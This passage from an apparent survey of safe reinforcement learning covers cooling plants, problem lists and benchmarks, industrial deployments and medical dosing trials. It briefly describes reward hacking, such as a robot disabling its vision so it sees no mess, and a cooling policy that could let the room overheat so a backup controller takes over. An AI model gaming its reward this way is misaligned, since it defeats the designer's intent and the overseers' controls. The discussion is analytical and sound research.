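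The plants changed while BCOOLER was learning. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them, and temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of the sensor errors. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor used to check whether the supply water met its 45 °F limit. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the supply water came out at 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, until BCOOLER adapted.

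Controlling the chillers also required predictions further ahead than the 15 minutes the networks could provide. To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand to choose how many chillers to run, and left the other settings to the learned model. They excluded the order in which the chillers start from the controller's choices, since the plant could change it only every few weeks.

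They could not tell how much each fix had helped. Testing one would have meant running the plant with and without it through a range of weather, and three months was too short for that. They noted that several of their difficulties matched the more general list of obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published in 2019.

### Later systems

Other groups avoided exploring on the real plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a test facility that cools servers with outside air, where trial and error could have overheated the servers or shut them down. The researchers collected data from the facility, built models to predict air temperature and humidity, trained a policy on those models, and then used it to control the real equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* reports that in Canada,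 the telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research organization, launched a model-based RL system to save energy at the company's network sites, where cooling uses about 40 percent of the energy.

The most extensive results since the Trane trials come from a commercial data center in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of records from the old controllers. For more than 2,000 hours during 2024, the policy set the fan speeds and valve openings of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The operator at first let it control 4 of the 10 or 11 units in each room, then 6, and finally all of them.

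The old controllers' records varied little here too. Zhan and colleagues partly made up for this by building knowledge of the room into their model, such as which units affect which sensors. They trained one network to predict how the room changes from one moment to the next and another to predict the same change backward in time, and penalized disagreement between the two. They also penalized the policy for departing from the recorded actions. In tests on a small facility with 22 servers, removing the backward-prediction requirement made the policy less efficient.

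They handled safety through the reward. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the reward includes a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)),

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and 25 is the limit. The penalty is 0.05 at 22 degrees, 0.31 at 24, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at 26. Because it starts to rise before the limit, the policy has a reason to keep some distance. As with any penalty in the reward, though, a large enough energy saving can outweigh it, and the designers choose its weight.

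In both server rooms, the cooling units used less energy relative to the servers:

| Units under learned control | Dates in 2024 | Room A (% of server energy) | Room B (% of server energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 6 May | 4.3–4.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7 to 9 May | 3.6–3.7 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 23 to 29 September | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| All | 1 to 2 days in October or November | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14 to 21 percent for the cooling units inside the server rooms, excluding the chillers and towers that supply their water. The highest figures compare a day or two in autumn with two days in May, so the comparisons within May are more reliable. In Room A, the units' average power fell by about 5 kilowatts, while the servers there use about 550 kilowatts. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could have shifted some of the work to the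 chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two short tests and found no noticeable change in the water temperature or the speed of the water pumps.

They observed no violations of the temperature limit. In a longer comparison on four units in Room B, the old controllers also stayed below 25 degrees for two weeks, so the limit was not especially hard to meet. They ran a harder test in the small test facility, where they lowered the limit to 22 degrees. Each method controlled the cooling for six hours at each of three server loads. Two competing RL methods saved energy by letting the air exceed the limit, while the new method stayed within it. The data center had not allowed the competing methods because nobody could vouch for their safety.

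*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a more gradual path for liquid cooling, in which a liquid carries heat away from the computing hardware. Its developers built a simulator based on the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer and checked it against the real system's behavior. They plan to train policies and develop a safety layer in the simulator, then test the policies on a small physical system. Next, a policy would run in "shadow mode" in a real data center, receiving live readings and calculating actions while the old controller stays in charge. It would then control some of the less critical equipment under supervision. Shadow mode is an easy way to find missing rules because it can reveal actions that an operator would reject, but it cannot show how the plant would respond to those actions, since the plant never carries them out.

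## Problem lists and benchmarks drawn from applications, 2016 to 2026

The people who ran turbines, tax offices and cooling plants described their safety problems in terms of their own machines and rules. Two widely read papers restated such problems in general form, so that researchers without access to such systems could work on them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) relies mostly on the example of an imaginary cleaning robot, while "Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning" (2019) draws on systems such as data centers and recommenders.

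### Five problems and an imaginary robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents, cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They thought scenarios about superintelligent machines made the discussion needlessly speculative, and looked for problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

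"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts five problems by what goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong reward, which leads to side effects or reward hacking. The right reward may be impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Or the reward may be right, but the system does harm while it is still learning (safe exploration) or in conditions unlike those it learned in (distributional shift).

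| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Real systems mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | None |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Ad placement; an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but picked up radio signals from a nearby PC |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's phone because it can seldom ask | None |
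| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Robot helicopters, industrial control |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory with methods that suit an office | Speech recognizers that are confidently wrong in noise |

The discussion of side effects shows what the imaginary robot was for. A designer can penalize breaking a vase, but cannot list every harmful thing a robot might do on the way to its goal. Since knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, Amodei and colleagues looked for a single penalty that would work for many robots. The simplest candidate is the distance d between the present state s_t and the initial state s₀, which makes the reward

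r′ = r − βd(s_t, s₀),

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty. Unfortunately, this robot would resist every change, including those made by other people. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing solves that problem, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalizing the robot's ability to influence its surroundings, measured in bits of information. By that measure a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because it offers only two choices. A robot might even break the vase now to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

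Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that real projects often use simpler, hand-written rules, but they doubted that anyone could write such rules for a system running a power grid. A programmer can make a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The Trane cooling trials later supported part of this concern, because managers could not list every limit in advance.

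Ad placement was Amodei and colleagues' clearest commercial example of reward hacking. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and so appear even more popular. A brief burst of clicks can then make an advertisement permanently dominant, and clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful. Amodei and colleagues noted that companies usually catch such an obvious loop in testing or replace it after losing some revenue. They expected reward hacking to become more serious as systems grew more complex, and it has since appeared in language models.

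Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose the fatal crashes of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 and a Tesla in Florida in 2016, because both companies used public roads to collect data for their software. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too much to react in time. US accident investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause of the Arizona crash and overreliance on automation as a key cause of the Florida crash.

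Their example of scalable oversight was an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines after seeing results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but so few cases were not enough to change the system's recommendations.

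These cases are better evidence about organizations than about RL. Raji and Dobbe do not present any of the systems as RL, and collecting data on public roads is not exploration in the usual sense of trying uncertain actions to learn from them. Still, a better exploration algorithm would not have led Uber's managers to monitor their drivers, and none of the five problems covers a safeguard that exists but nobody uses.

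### Nine challenges from working systems

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, asked why RL did so well in simulators and so rarely reached products. One of them, Todd Hester, had also coauthored the safety layer paper. They later wrote that the list came from their own experience and that of their collaborators in applying RL to real systems. They named applications for most of the nine challenges:

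| Challenge | Applications named |
|---|---|
| Learning offline from an existing controller's logs | None in particular |
| Learning on the real system from little data | Online advertising and drug therapy, where results can take months |
| Large, continuous sets of states and actions | Recommenders, Google's data center cooling |
| Safety constraints | None in particular, but limits on temperature, contact force and battery level serve as examples |
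| Hidden or changing conditions | Worn motors, clogged pipes, the moods of a recommender's users |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Factory robots and recommenders, which must work for every robot or user |
| Policies that operators can understand | None in particular |
| Decisions in real time | Recommenders (milliseconds), building controls (minutes) |
| Delays | A robot vehicle's brakes, recommendations whose results take weeks to appear |

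The two lists overlap on three points: harm during learning, changes in operating conditions, and the assumption that the designer's reward is probably wrong. They differ on how the reward goes wrong. In the 2016 paper, the robot finds a loophole, while in the 2019 paper, a product owner asks for one measure to improve and then discovers others that should not have been allowed to get worse. New York's tax department could have had this latter problem if its rules had not protected debtors from a policy rewarded mainly for collecting money.

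The five problems do not include delays, speed, the number of variables or the need for explanations. An engineer would soon run into all of these, but they are easy to overlook when the example is an imaginary robot whose sensors and motors work instantly. The 2019 list, in turn, does not include systems that tamper with their own reward, and it has no close counterpart to scalable oversight. The nearest item is delayed reward, but waiting weeks for a result is different from needing a person to spend hours judging it.

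They also disagree somewhat about backup controllers. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting a system explore freely as long as a trusted policy could rescue it, as a pilot may dive when high enough to recover. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accepted that a plant may have such a controller but argued that the learned policy should not depend on it. Otherwise a cooling policy could save energy by repeatedly letting the room heat up until the backup took over. Most systems that have run real plants do depend on a backup, though their designers add other limits so that it seldom has to act.

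### Limits that the records do not show

The 2019 paper makes two observations about safety that are hard to arrive at without a real plant. One is that logs contain very few violations. If an old controller makes a decision every five minutes and breaks a temperature limit once in 100,000 decisions, a year of records has 105,120 decisions and about one violation. This excellent safety record gives a learner far too little data to predict when the limit is in danger of being broken.

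Operators and product managers also often take constraints for granted and never state them. If nobody has ever run a pump dry, the log has no example of the damage and the operator may not think to mention it, so a learner may get no warning from either. The log also doesn't show whether an action is missing because it is dangerous or because the old controller never needed it.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered a single total of all violations a good summary, but recommended keeping a separate count for each constraint as well. With K constraints and T steps, the separate counts form a list,

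J(π) = (Σ c₁(s_t, a_t), Σ c₂(s_t, a_t), …, Σ c_K(s_t, a_t)),

where each sum runs over the T steps and c_j is 1 if the policy breaks constraint j at that step and 0 otherwise. Imagine two walking robots with ten violations each. One has moved a joint slightly too fast ten times, so its list is (10, 0). The other has done so nine times and fallen on its head once, so its list is (9, 1). The totals are equal, but the owner of the second robot needs a new head.

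The paper points to budgeted MDPs for cases where owners would accept small violations but cannot name a limit. An ordinary constrained MDP needs a fixed limit V_k before learning starts. The budgeted version learns how the best policy changes with the limit, so the owner can compare the rewards at different limits before choosing one. This suits a manager who would accept half a degree of extra heat for a large energy saving. It does not help with a constraint that nobody has mentioned, because the learner has no cost to measure.

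### The 2020 experiments

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, turned eight of the nine challenges into tests. They left out explanations because they are hard to score objectively. The tests use four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems. One task is to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and the other three are to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each task and repeated every run with five random seeds.

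The challenges reduced performance by very different amounts when tested separately. Delays in sensor readings and actions quickly reduced performance. Delayed rewards mattered much less except on the humanoid task. On the other tasks, performance fell noticeably only when the reward delay approached 100 steps. Adding irrelevant random inputs hardly changed final performance, but sensors that froze or dropped out reduced it considerably.

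The researchers then combined the challenges. The easy setting delays actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten, adds some noise and ten useless inputs, and gives sensors a 1 percent chance of failing for a single step. It also varies the machine slightly from one episode to the next, for example by changing the pole's length by up to 10 percent. Either algorithm could come close to its best performance with any one of these disturbances alone. With all of them together, D4PG's average scores fell sharply:

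| Setting | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did no better in the easy setting, where its humanoid score fell from 788 to about 1. Neither algorithm was designed for these conditions, and the researchers had tuned both for the undisturbed tasks. The results therefore show that the standard methods were fragile, but they do not show that the combined problem is unsolvable. They also suggest that an algorithm can pass a separate test for each challenge and still fail in a plant that has all of them at once.

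Learning from logs worked poorly even without the other challenges. The logs came from policies about three-quarters as good as the best ones, and D4PG learned nothing useful from them. Critic regularized regression, a method designed for offline learning, performed decently with the walker and the four-legged robot but failed with the humanoid and the cart. When the logs came from the easy combined setting, critic regularized regression made progress only with the four-legged robot.

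The safety tests are the least developed part. Each task has a set of yes-or-no limits, which for the cart cover its position, its acceleration and the speed of the pole when nearly upright. In the main test the learner ignored these limits, so the numbers measure only how often a policy breaks rules that it has no reason to follow. Another test mixed the two aims into one reward,

r_m = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c,

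where r_b is the reward for the task, r_c is the number of limits met at that step and α sets the balance. Suppose a fast movement earns 0.9 for the task and meets one of three limits, while a careful one earns 0.2 and meets all three. With α = 0.1 the fast movement scores 0.91 and the careful one 0.48. With α = 0.5 they score 0.95 and 1.6. In the experiments, raising α soon reduced the violations, but raising it too far ruined the performance of the task.

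The combined benchmark leaves out the safety limits and the mixed reward. An algorithm could get the best score while breaking every safety limit in the suite. This omission is odd because the project began with the needs of real plants, whose owners would check the limits first.

### What the test problems keep

A benchmark has to be easy to run and repeat, so its designers always leave out something from the application. The 2020 suite keeps the physical difficulties of running a plant. It can simulate wear by changing part of the machine slightly each episode and then resetting it, as if a technician had replaced it. The chillers in the Trane trials behaved similarly, losing efficiency until someone cleaned them. The suite leaves out the people who run the plant. All its limits are specified from the start, and no operator objects to a decision or switches the policy off.

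Amodei and colleagues had proposed test problems much further from industry. One was a toy world in which a learner moves a block past many vases without being told that vases matter. They wanted the obstacles to change each time so the learner could not memorize them. For safe exploration, they wanted a broad set of environments with different hidden dangers, and saw helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations as partial examples.

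AI Safety Gridworlds, released in 2017, follows this approach with tasks on small boards of squares. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which the learner has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel had studied irreversibility with a simulated rover, and this task leaves out the terrain, the slope limits and the uncertainty about the ground, which makes failures easy to see and diagnose. Solving it is still far from solving the rover's problem, because the hard part on Mars is knowing which moves are irreversible.

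Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is closer to robotics. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe it as a flat world with safety limits that depend on location. It therefore includes a problem that a delivery robot would face, reaching a goal without entering dangerous places. Limits based on location do little to represent the dangers in a turbine or a cooling plant, such as vibration, overheating and too many starts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered their own suite harder and more varied, though they were comparing it with a competitor.

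The Industrial Benchmark from Siemens imitates the difficulty of industrial control without modeling any particular plant. This lets a company share its experience without publishing details of its customers' equipment, but it also means that nobody can check a result against a real plant.

### How deployed systems use RL

In most of the confirmed deployments in Rawat's 2026 survey, designers gave the learner a small part of an existing system. Many of the challenges on these lists therefore hardly arose, and companies could deploy RL before algorithms had overcome them. The survey leaves robotics, games and language models to other works, and finds that field applications in the remaining areas are rare and seldom well documented.

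At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a conventional program assigns drivers to passengers every two seconds to maximize the total score of all the pairs. RL only estimates how much a driver can expect to earn later from each location, which is part of the score. For example, a driver's present location might be worth 20 yuan in later income. A trip to a suburb pays 10 yuan and ends in a place worth 14, while a trip downtown pays 8 and ends in a place worth 22. Ignoring discounting, the suburban trip scores 10 + 14 − 20 = 4 and the downtown trip scores 8 + 22 − 20 = 10. The real score also depends on the pickup distance and the chance that someone cancels.

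DiDi tested this for two weeks in five cities, switching between the old and new versions every three hours. Drivers' income rose by 1.3 percent on average, ranging from a 2.0 percent gain in one city to a 0.7 percent loss in another. A bad estimate could lead to worse assignments but not impossible ones, because the conventional program still made the assignments.

Other companies divided the work in a similar way:

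- At China Lodging Group, the learned policy recommended only an average discount. A linear program then decided how many rooms to offer to each type of customer. Managers could read the whole policy from a table.
- Alibaba's DeepStock learns a target for the total stock of a product. The order is the target minus the stock already in the warehouse or on its way, so a target of 500 with 420 in stock gives an order of 80. This is a classical rule in inventory management. With it, one RL algorithm needed 11 rounds of tuning instead of 17 to beat a competing method.
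- Meta kept its existing formula for bidding on advertisements and used RL to choose a couple of dozen numbers in it. The company discarded the neural networks after training.

Meta's bidder also brought research on offline learning into a product. Its learner used an adapted form of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log so that the policy does not favor actions whose rewards were never observed. In Meta's simulator, a weight of 0.1 on this correction gave steady learning, 0.01 gave abrupt swings, and 1.0 kept the policy so close to the old one that it gained almost nothing. Engineers could not tell from the logs alone which version was best, so they used the simulator to choose one before the live test. Even so, the method only adjusted a formula that the company already trusted and did not set the auction bids itself.

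Facebook's Horizon platform tests whether a task needs RL at all, a question that comes before any of the nine challenges. It trains a model on past data to predict the next state and reward. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, an ordinary prediction model will do. If no feature both responds to the action and predicts the reward, estimating the return of each action without planning ahead is enough. In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mentioned the choice of suitable problems as a further obstacle but left it out of their suite.

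These examples suggest that companies have made their systems safe mostly by limiting what the policy controls, and much less by using algorithms that learn to respect limits. The list of nine challenges still describes their difficulties well, since Rawat's cases include learning from logs, delayed results and managers who want to understand a decision. But to help these companies, researchers would need to study how a learner and an existing optimizer work together, which none of the benchmarks above tests. The evidence also overrepresents companies that chose to publish, and concerns differ between industries such as advertising and chemical production.

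### Deciding whether to deploy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, treat the decision to deploy as the research problem. Their method takes an already trained policy and outputs a decision to deploy it, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. The owner has to supply a "deployment contract", which states the conditions the plant will face, how often a policy may fail in them and which controller to fall back on. In the experiments, 70 percent of the conditions were normal and 30 percent stressful, and a policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5 percent of them.

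A policy fails in a given condition if its score drops below 0.8. The score is

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3w + 0.2t/H),

where v is the rate of violations, w measures the worst cases, t is the time needed to recover and H is the length of the run. Because this is a weighted sum, good results on one item can make up for bad results on another. A policy that breaks its limits 20 percent of the time loses only 0.1 for that and may still pass. An owner with a limit that must hold at every step would need a stricter definition.

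The method then works in three stages:

1. Search in simulation for the conditions where the policy begins to fail. A Gaussian process predicts the score in conditions not yet tried, and the search favors those where the prediction is near 0.8, uncertain, and likely to occur under the contract.
2. Use the results to predict the risk p that the policy is unsafe. Compare earlier predictions with what happened for about 500 other policies, and calculate a safety margin q from the cases where the predictions were too optimistic.
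3. Deploy the policy if p + q is at most 0.05. Reject it if p is above 0.05, and abstain otherwise.

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10 percent with their settings. This limit applies to all policies that go through the procedure, so the share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. For example, if 100 policies go through the procedure and the method deploys 20, of which 8 are unsafe, the result is within the guarantee because 8 out of 100 is less than 10 percent, but 40 percent of the deployed policies are unsafe. The proof also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 others. A company that trains twenty policies and submits the one with the best simulated results does not meet that assumption.

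All the tests were simulations. One used a company's private model of a paper machine, which must keep the paper's weight within 2 percent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 percent. The other used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant from 1993 with 52 measurements, 12 controls and 21 kinds of disturbance. On average, 4.4 percent of the policies the method deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6 percent of policies and needed 152 simulated runs to search for failures, compared with 320 for the competing method.

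The results depend heavily on the contract. The share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 percent figure to 9.2 percent, but it requires new data from the conditions that the contract did not describe. In Darmstadt, even a carefully calibrated simulator had predicted a saving that did not occur in the factory. Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and recommend checking it against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before it takes control.

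## Medical treatment, 2015 to 2026

Doctors often choose a dose, watch the result and choose again, a repeated decision that an MDP can describe. But nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and a patient harmed by a bad choice cannot be reset. Since 2015 researchers have looked for safer ways to learn which treatments to give. Some algorithms cautiously tried different treatments on the patient, some learned from hospital records, and some learned during a clinical trial in which they controlled only a small part of the treatment.

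### Cautious search for a stimulation setting

After a severe spinal cord injury, electrical stimulation of the cord can help a patient move paralyzed muscles. The best setting differs between patients, so someone has to search for it, and a bad setting can be painful or set back recovery. In 2015 Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published SafeOpt, an algorithm for searches in which every trial must be acceptable.

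The problem is simpler than an MDP because there is no changing state. Each trial applies a setting x and returns a noisy measurement of its score f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a constant L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. It gives each setting a range, from l(x) to u(x), that contains the true score with high probability.
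2. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
3. Mark the settings in the set that might enlarge it further. These are the ones where u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ still outside.
4. Mark the settings that might be the best, meaning that u(x) is at least as high as the highest l in the set.
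5. Try the marked setting with the widest range, then return to step 1.

As a made-up example, suppose the setting is a current in milliamperes (mA), the score must stay at 4 or above, and L is 2 points per mA. A setting of 3 mA is known to score at least 7. Every setting within 1.5 mA of it must then score at least 7 − 2 × 1.5 = 4, so the safe set runs from 1.5 to 4.5 mA. Three of its settings look like this:

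| Current (mA) | Range of possible scores | Might enlarge the set? | Might be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 to 6.5 | Yes, down to 0.75 mA | No, since 6.5 is below 7 |
| 3.0 | 7 to 8 | Yes, up to 5 mA | Yes |
| 4.5 | 4 to 9 | Yes, up to 7 mA | Yes |

Of these settings, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest range, 4.5 mA. If the result narrows that range to between 5 and 6, the safe set grows to include 5 mA, and 4.5 mA is no longer a candidate for the best setting.

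Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. It cannot find a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region. The guarantee depends on L, which someone has to supply. If the score in the example could really change by 3 points per mA, a current of 4.5 mA might score as low as 2.5. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause later applied the same idea to a rover that has to travel between measurements.

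Sui and colleagues evaluated SafeOpt on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, among other applications, and its successors were later tested on patients. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduced StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then searches it for the best setting. Its developers used it with tetraplegic patients to find the stimulation frequency and amplitude that best helped them grip. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region. Their judgment is useful evidence, but nobody could check it by testing settings outside that region.

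A later method had to choose among many more electrode patterns. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), therapists first gave one patient 132 stimulations with settings they normally used. Of the next 504, the algorithm chose 441 and the therapist chose the rest. Each lasted 0.8 seconds. The aim was to activate one muscle without the others, scored as

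selectivity = μ_i/(1 + sum of the other muscles' responses),

where μ_i is the response of the target muscle. A response of 0.6 with 0.2 elsewhere scores 0.5, while a stronger response of 0.9 with 1.25 elsewhere scores only 0.4. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers limited the search to electrode patterns consistent with clinical experience. The safety of the experiment therefore rested on these precautions as well as on the algorithm.

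A patient in intensive care may receive only a few doses before the outcome is decided, far fewer than the hundreds of trials that are possible when each takes a second and its effect appears at once.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat the collapse with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from hospital records for choosing both doses.

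They trained it on records from a Boston hospital, which included about 17,000 suitable intensive care admissions, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering program sorted the patients' measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors made 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

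On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate that it had a higher expected return than the doctors' policy. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the learned policy's recommendations.

The second finding is weaker evidence for the policy than it seems, because mortality could be lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's even if its advice made no difference. A patient who is recovering well may need neither drug, so the doctor and the policy both choose zero and the patient survives. A dying patient may receive unusually large doses that differ from the policy's.

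### Causes missing from the record

Doctors see things that they don't enter in a database. Suppose that mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, leads doctors to give a high dose, but the records used for learning leave it out. In this made-up example, 200 patients have the same recorded state:

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 6 of 10 died (60%) |
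| Normal skin | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 18 of 90 died (20%) |
| All patients | 42 of 100 died (42%) | 24 of 100 died (24%) |

The high dose lowers mortality by 10 percentage points in both kinds of patient. Doctors gave it mostly to the sicker patients, so its mortality in the bottom row is higher than that of the low dose, and a learner given only that row would recommend the low dose for everyone. More records of the same kind would increase the statistical confidence in this wrong recommendation.

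Critics also objected to the AI Clinician's recommendations themselves. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that they often departed from bedside doctors' best understanding of treatment. Russell Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers should examine what the policy would do to individual patients, not only its average score. An odd recommendation might be a discovery or an error, and the table shows how the same kind of data can produce an error.

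### How few patients can carry an estimate

As in online marketing, importance weights multiply over a series of decisions, and 72 hours of treatment contain 18 four-hour blocks. If a new policy recommends exactly one dose in each block, a patient's record counts as evidence about it only if the doctor gave the recommended dose in all 18. Suppose doctors agree with the policy 80 percent of the time, independently in each block. The chance that all 18 doses match is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8 percent, so about 18 of every 1,000 records are usable. With 50 percent agreement, the chance is about 4 in a million.

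The matching patients also have unequal weights. Suppose ten patients match, one with a weight of 400 and nine with a weight of 25 each. The first patient and six of the others survived. The usual method for such records, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimated survival rate is

(400 + 6 × 25)/(400 + 9 × 25) = 550/625 = 88 percent.

If the first patient had died, the estimate would be 150/625, or 24 percent. Statisticians measure this weakness with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 625²/(400² + 9 × 25²), or about 2.4, so the estimate is about as reliable as one from two or three patients, even though the database may hold thousands.

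### Replies and guidelines

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to interest in their work by giving further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They said it bridged two very different research communities, intensive care and machine learning.

Komorowski, Faisal and Leo Celi also co-wrote the guidelines for RL in health care that Omer Gottesman and colleagues published in 2019. Under the guidelines, researchers should check whether the learner has all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample is after weighting, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future patients. A reward for reaching a target blood pressure, for example, could teach a policy to give harmful amounts of vasopressor. The policy might also fail at another hospital, or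 at the same one after its standard of care changes.

In 2022 a group that included some of the AI Clinician's developers compared its advice with doctors' decisions in four hazardous situations. Using records, they found that it made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the situations and did not differ significantly in the fourth. They then changed the reward to discourage such choices and retrained the system. The work partly addresses the complaint about implausible advice, but only for hazards that experts had thought to define.

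*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions about recorded cases using an interface that showed the AI Clinician's recommendations. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. If a hospital introduced such a system, treatment would therefore depend on both the policy and the doctors' decisions, so evaluating the policy alone would not show how patients would be treated. None of these studies let the AI Clinician affect a patient's treatment.

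### Insulin doses with a doctor's approval

A hospital in Shanghai applied reinforcement learning to insulin dosing, where the effect on blood sugar appears within hours. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used records of 12,981 inpatients to train a model of how a patient's blood sugar responds to treatment, then trained a dosing policy on that model. Training also penalized the policy for departing from the doses doctors had given, to keep its choices within the range of normal practice.

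The patient model's predictions of blood sugar were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one set of records, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The reward was −1 for every reading below about 3.9 mmol/L, so it did not train the policy to avoid life-threatening readings more than slightly low ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy in stages before treating anyone with it. They compared its recommendations for 226 doses with those of 15 doctors, using an expert panel's opinion as the reference. The policy differed from the panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. The team then connected the system to the hospital's records, where doctors at the bedside reviewed its plans and could use the ones they accepted.

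The trial took place in 2022 with 16 inpatients, each treated for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. The doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L and the time in the target range rose from 61 to 86 percent. Time below the range hardly changed, going from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

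The trial had no control group, and blood sugar improved by about as much as one would expect from good ordinary care. In their sample size calculation, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower it from 11 mmol/L by 2.5 mmol/L, and it fell by the same amount under the policy. The safety result also depends on both the policy and the doctors, because the doses the doctors rejected may have been the risky ones. The trial shows that a policy learned from records can give usable advice under supervision in a ward with standard meals, but not that it treats patients better than their doctors would.

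### HeartSteps and the cost of one more message

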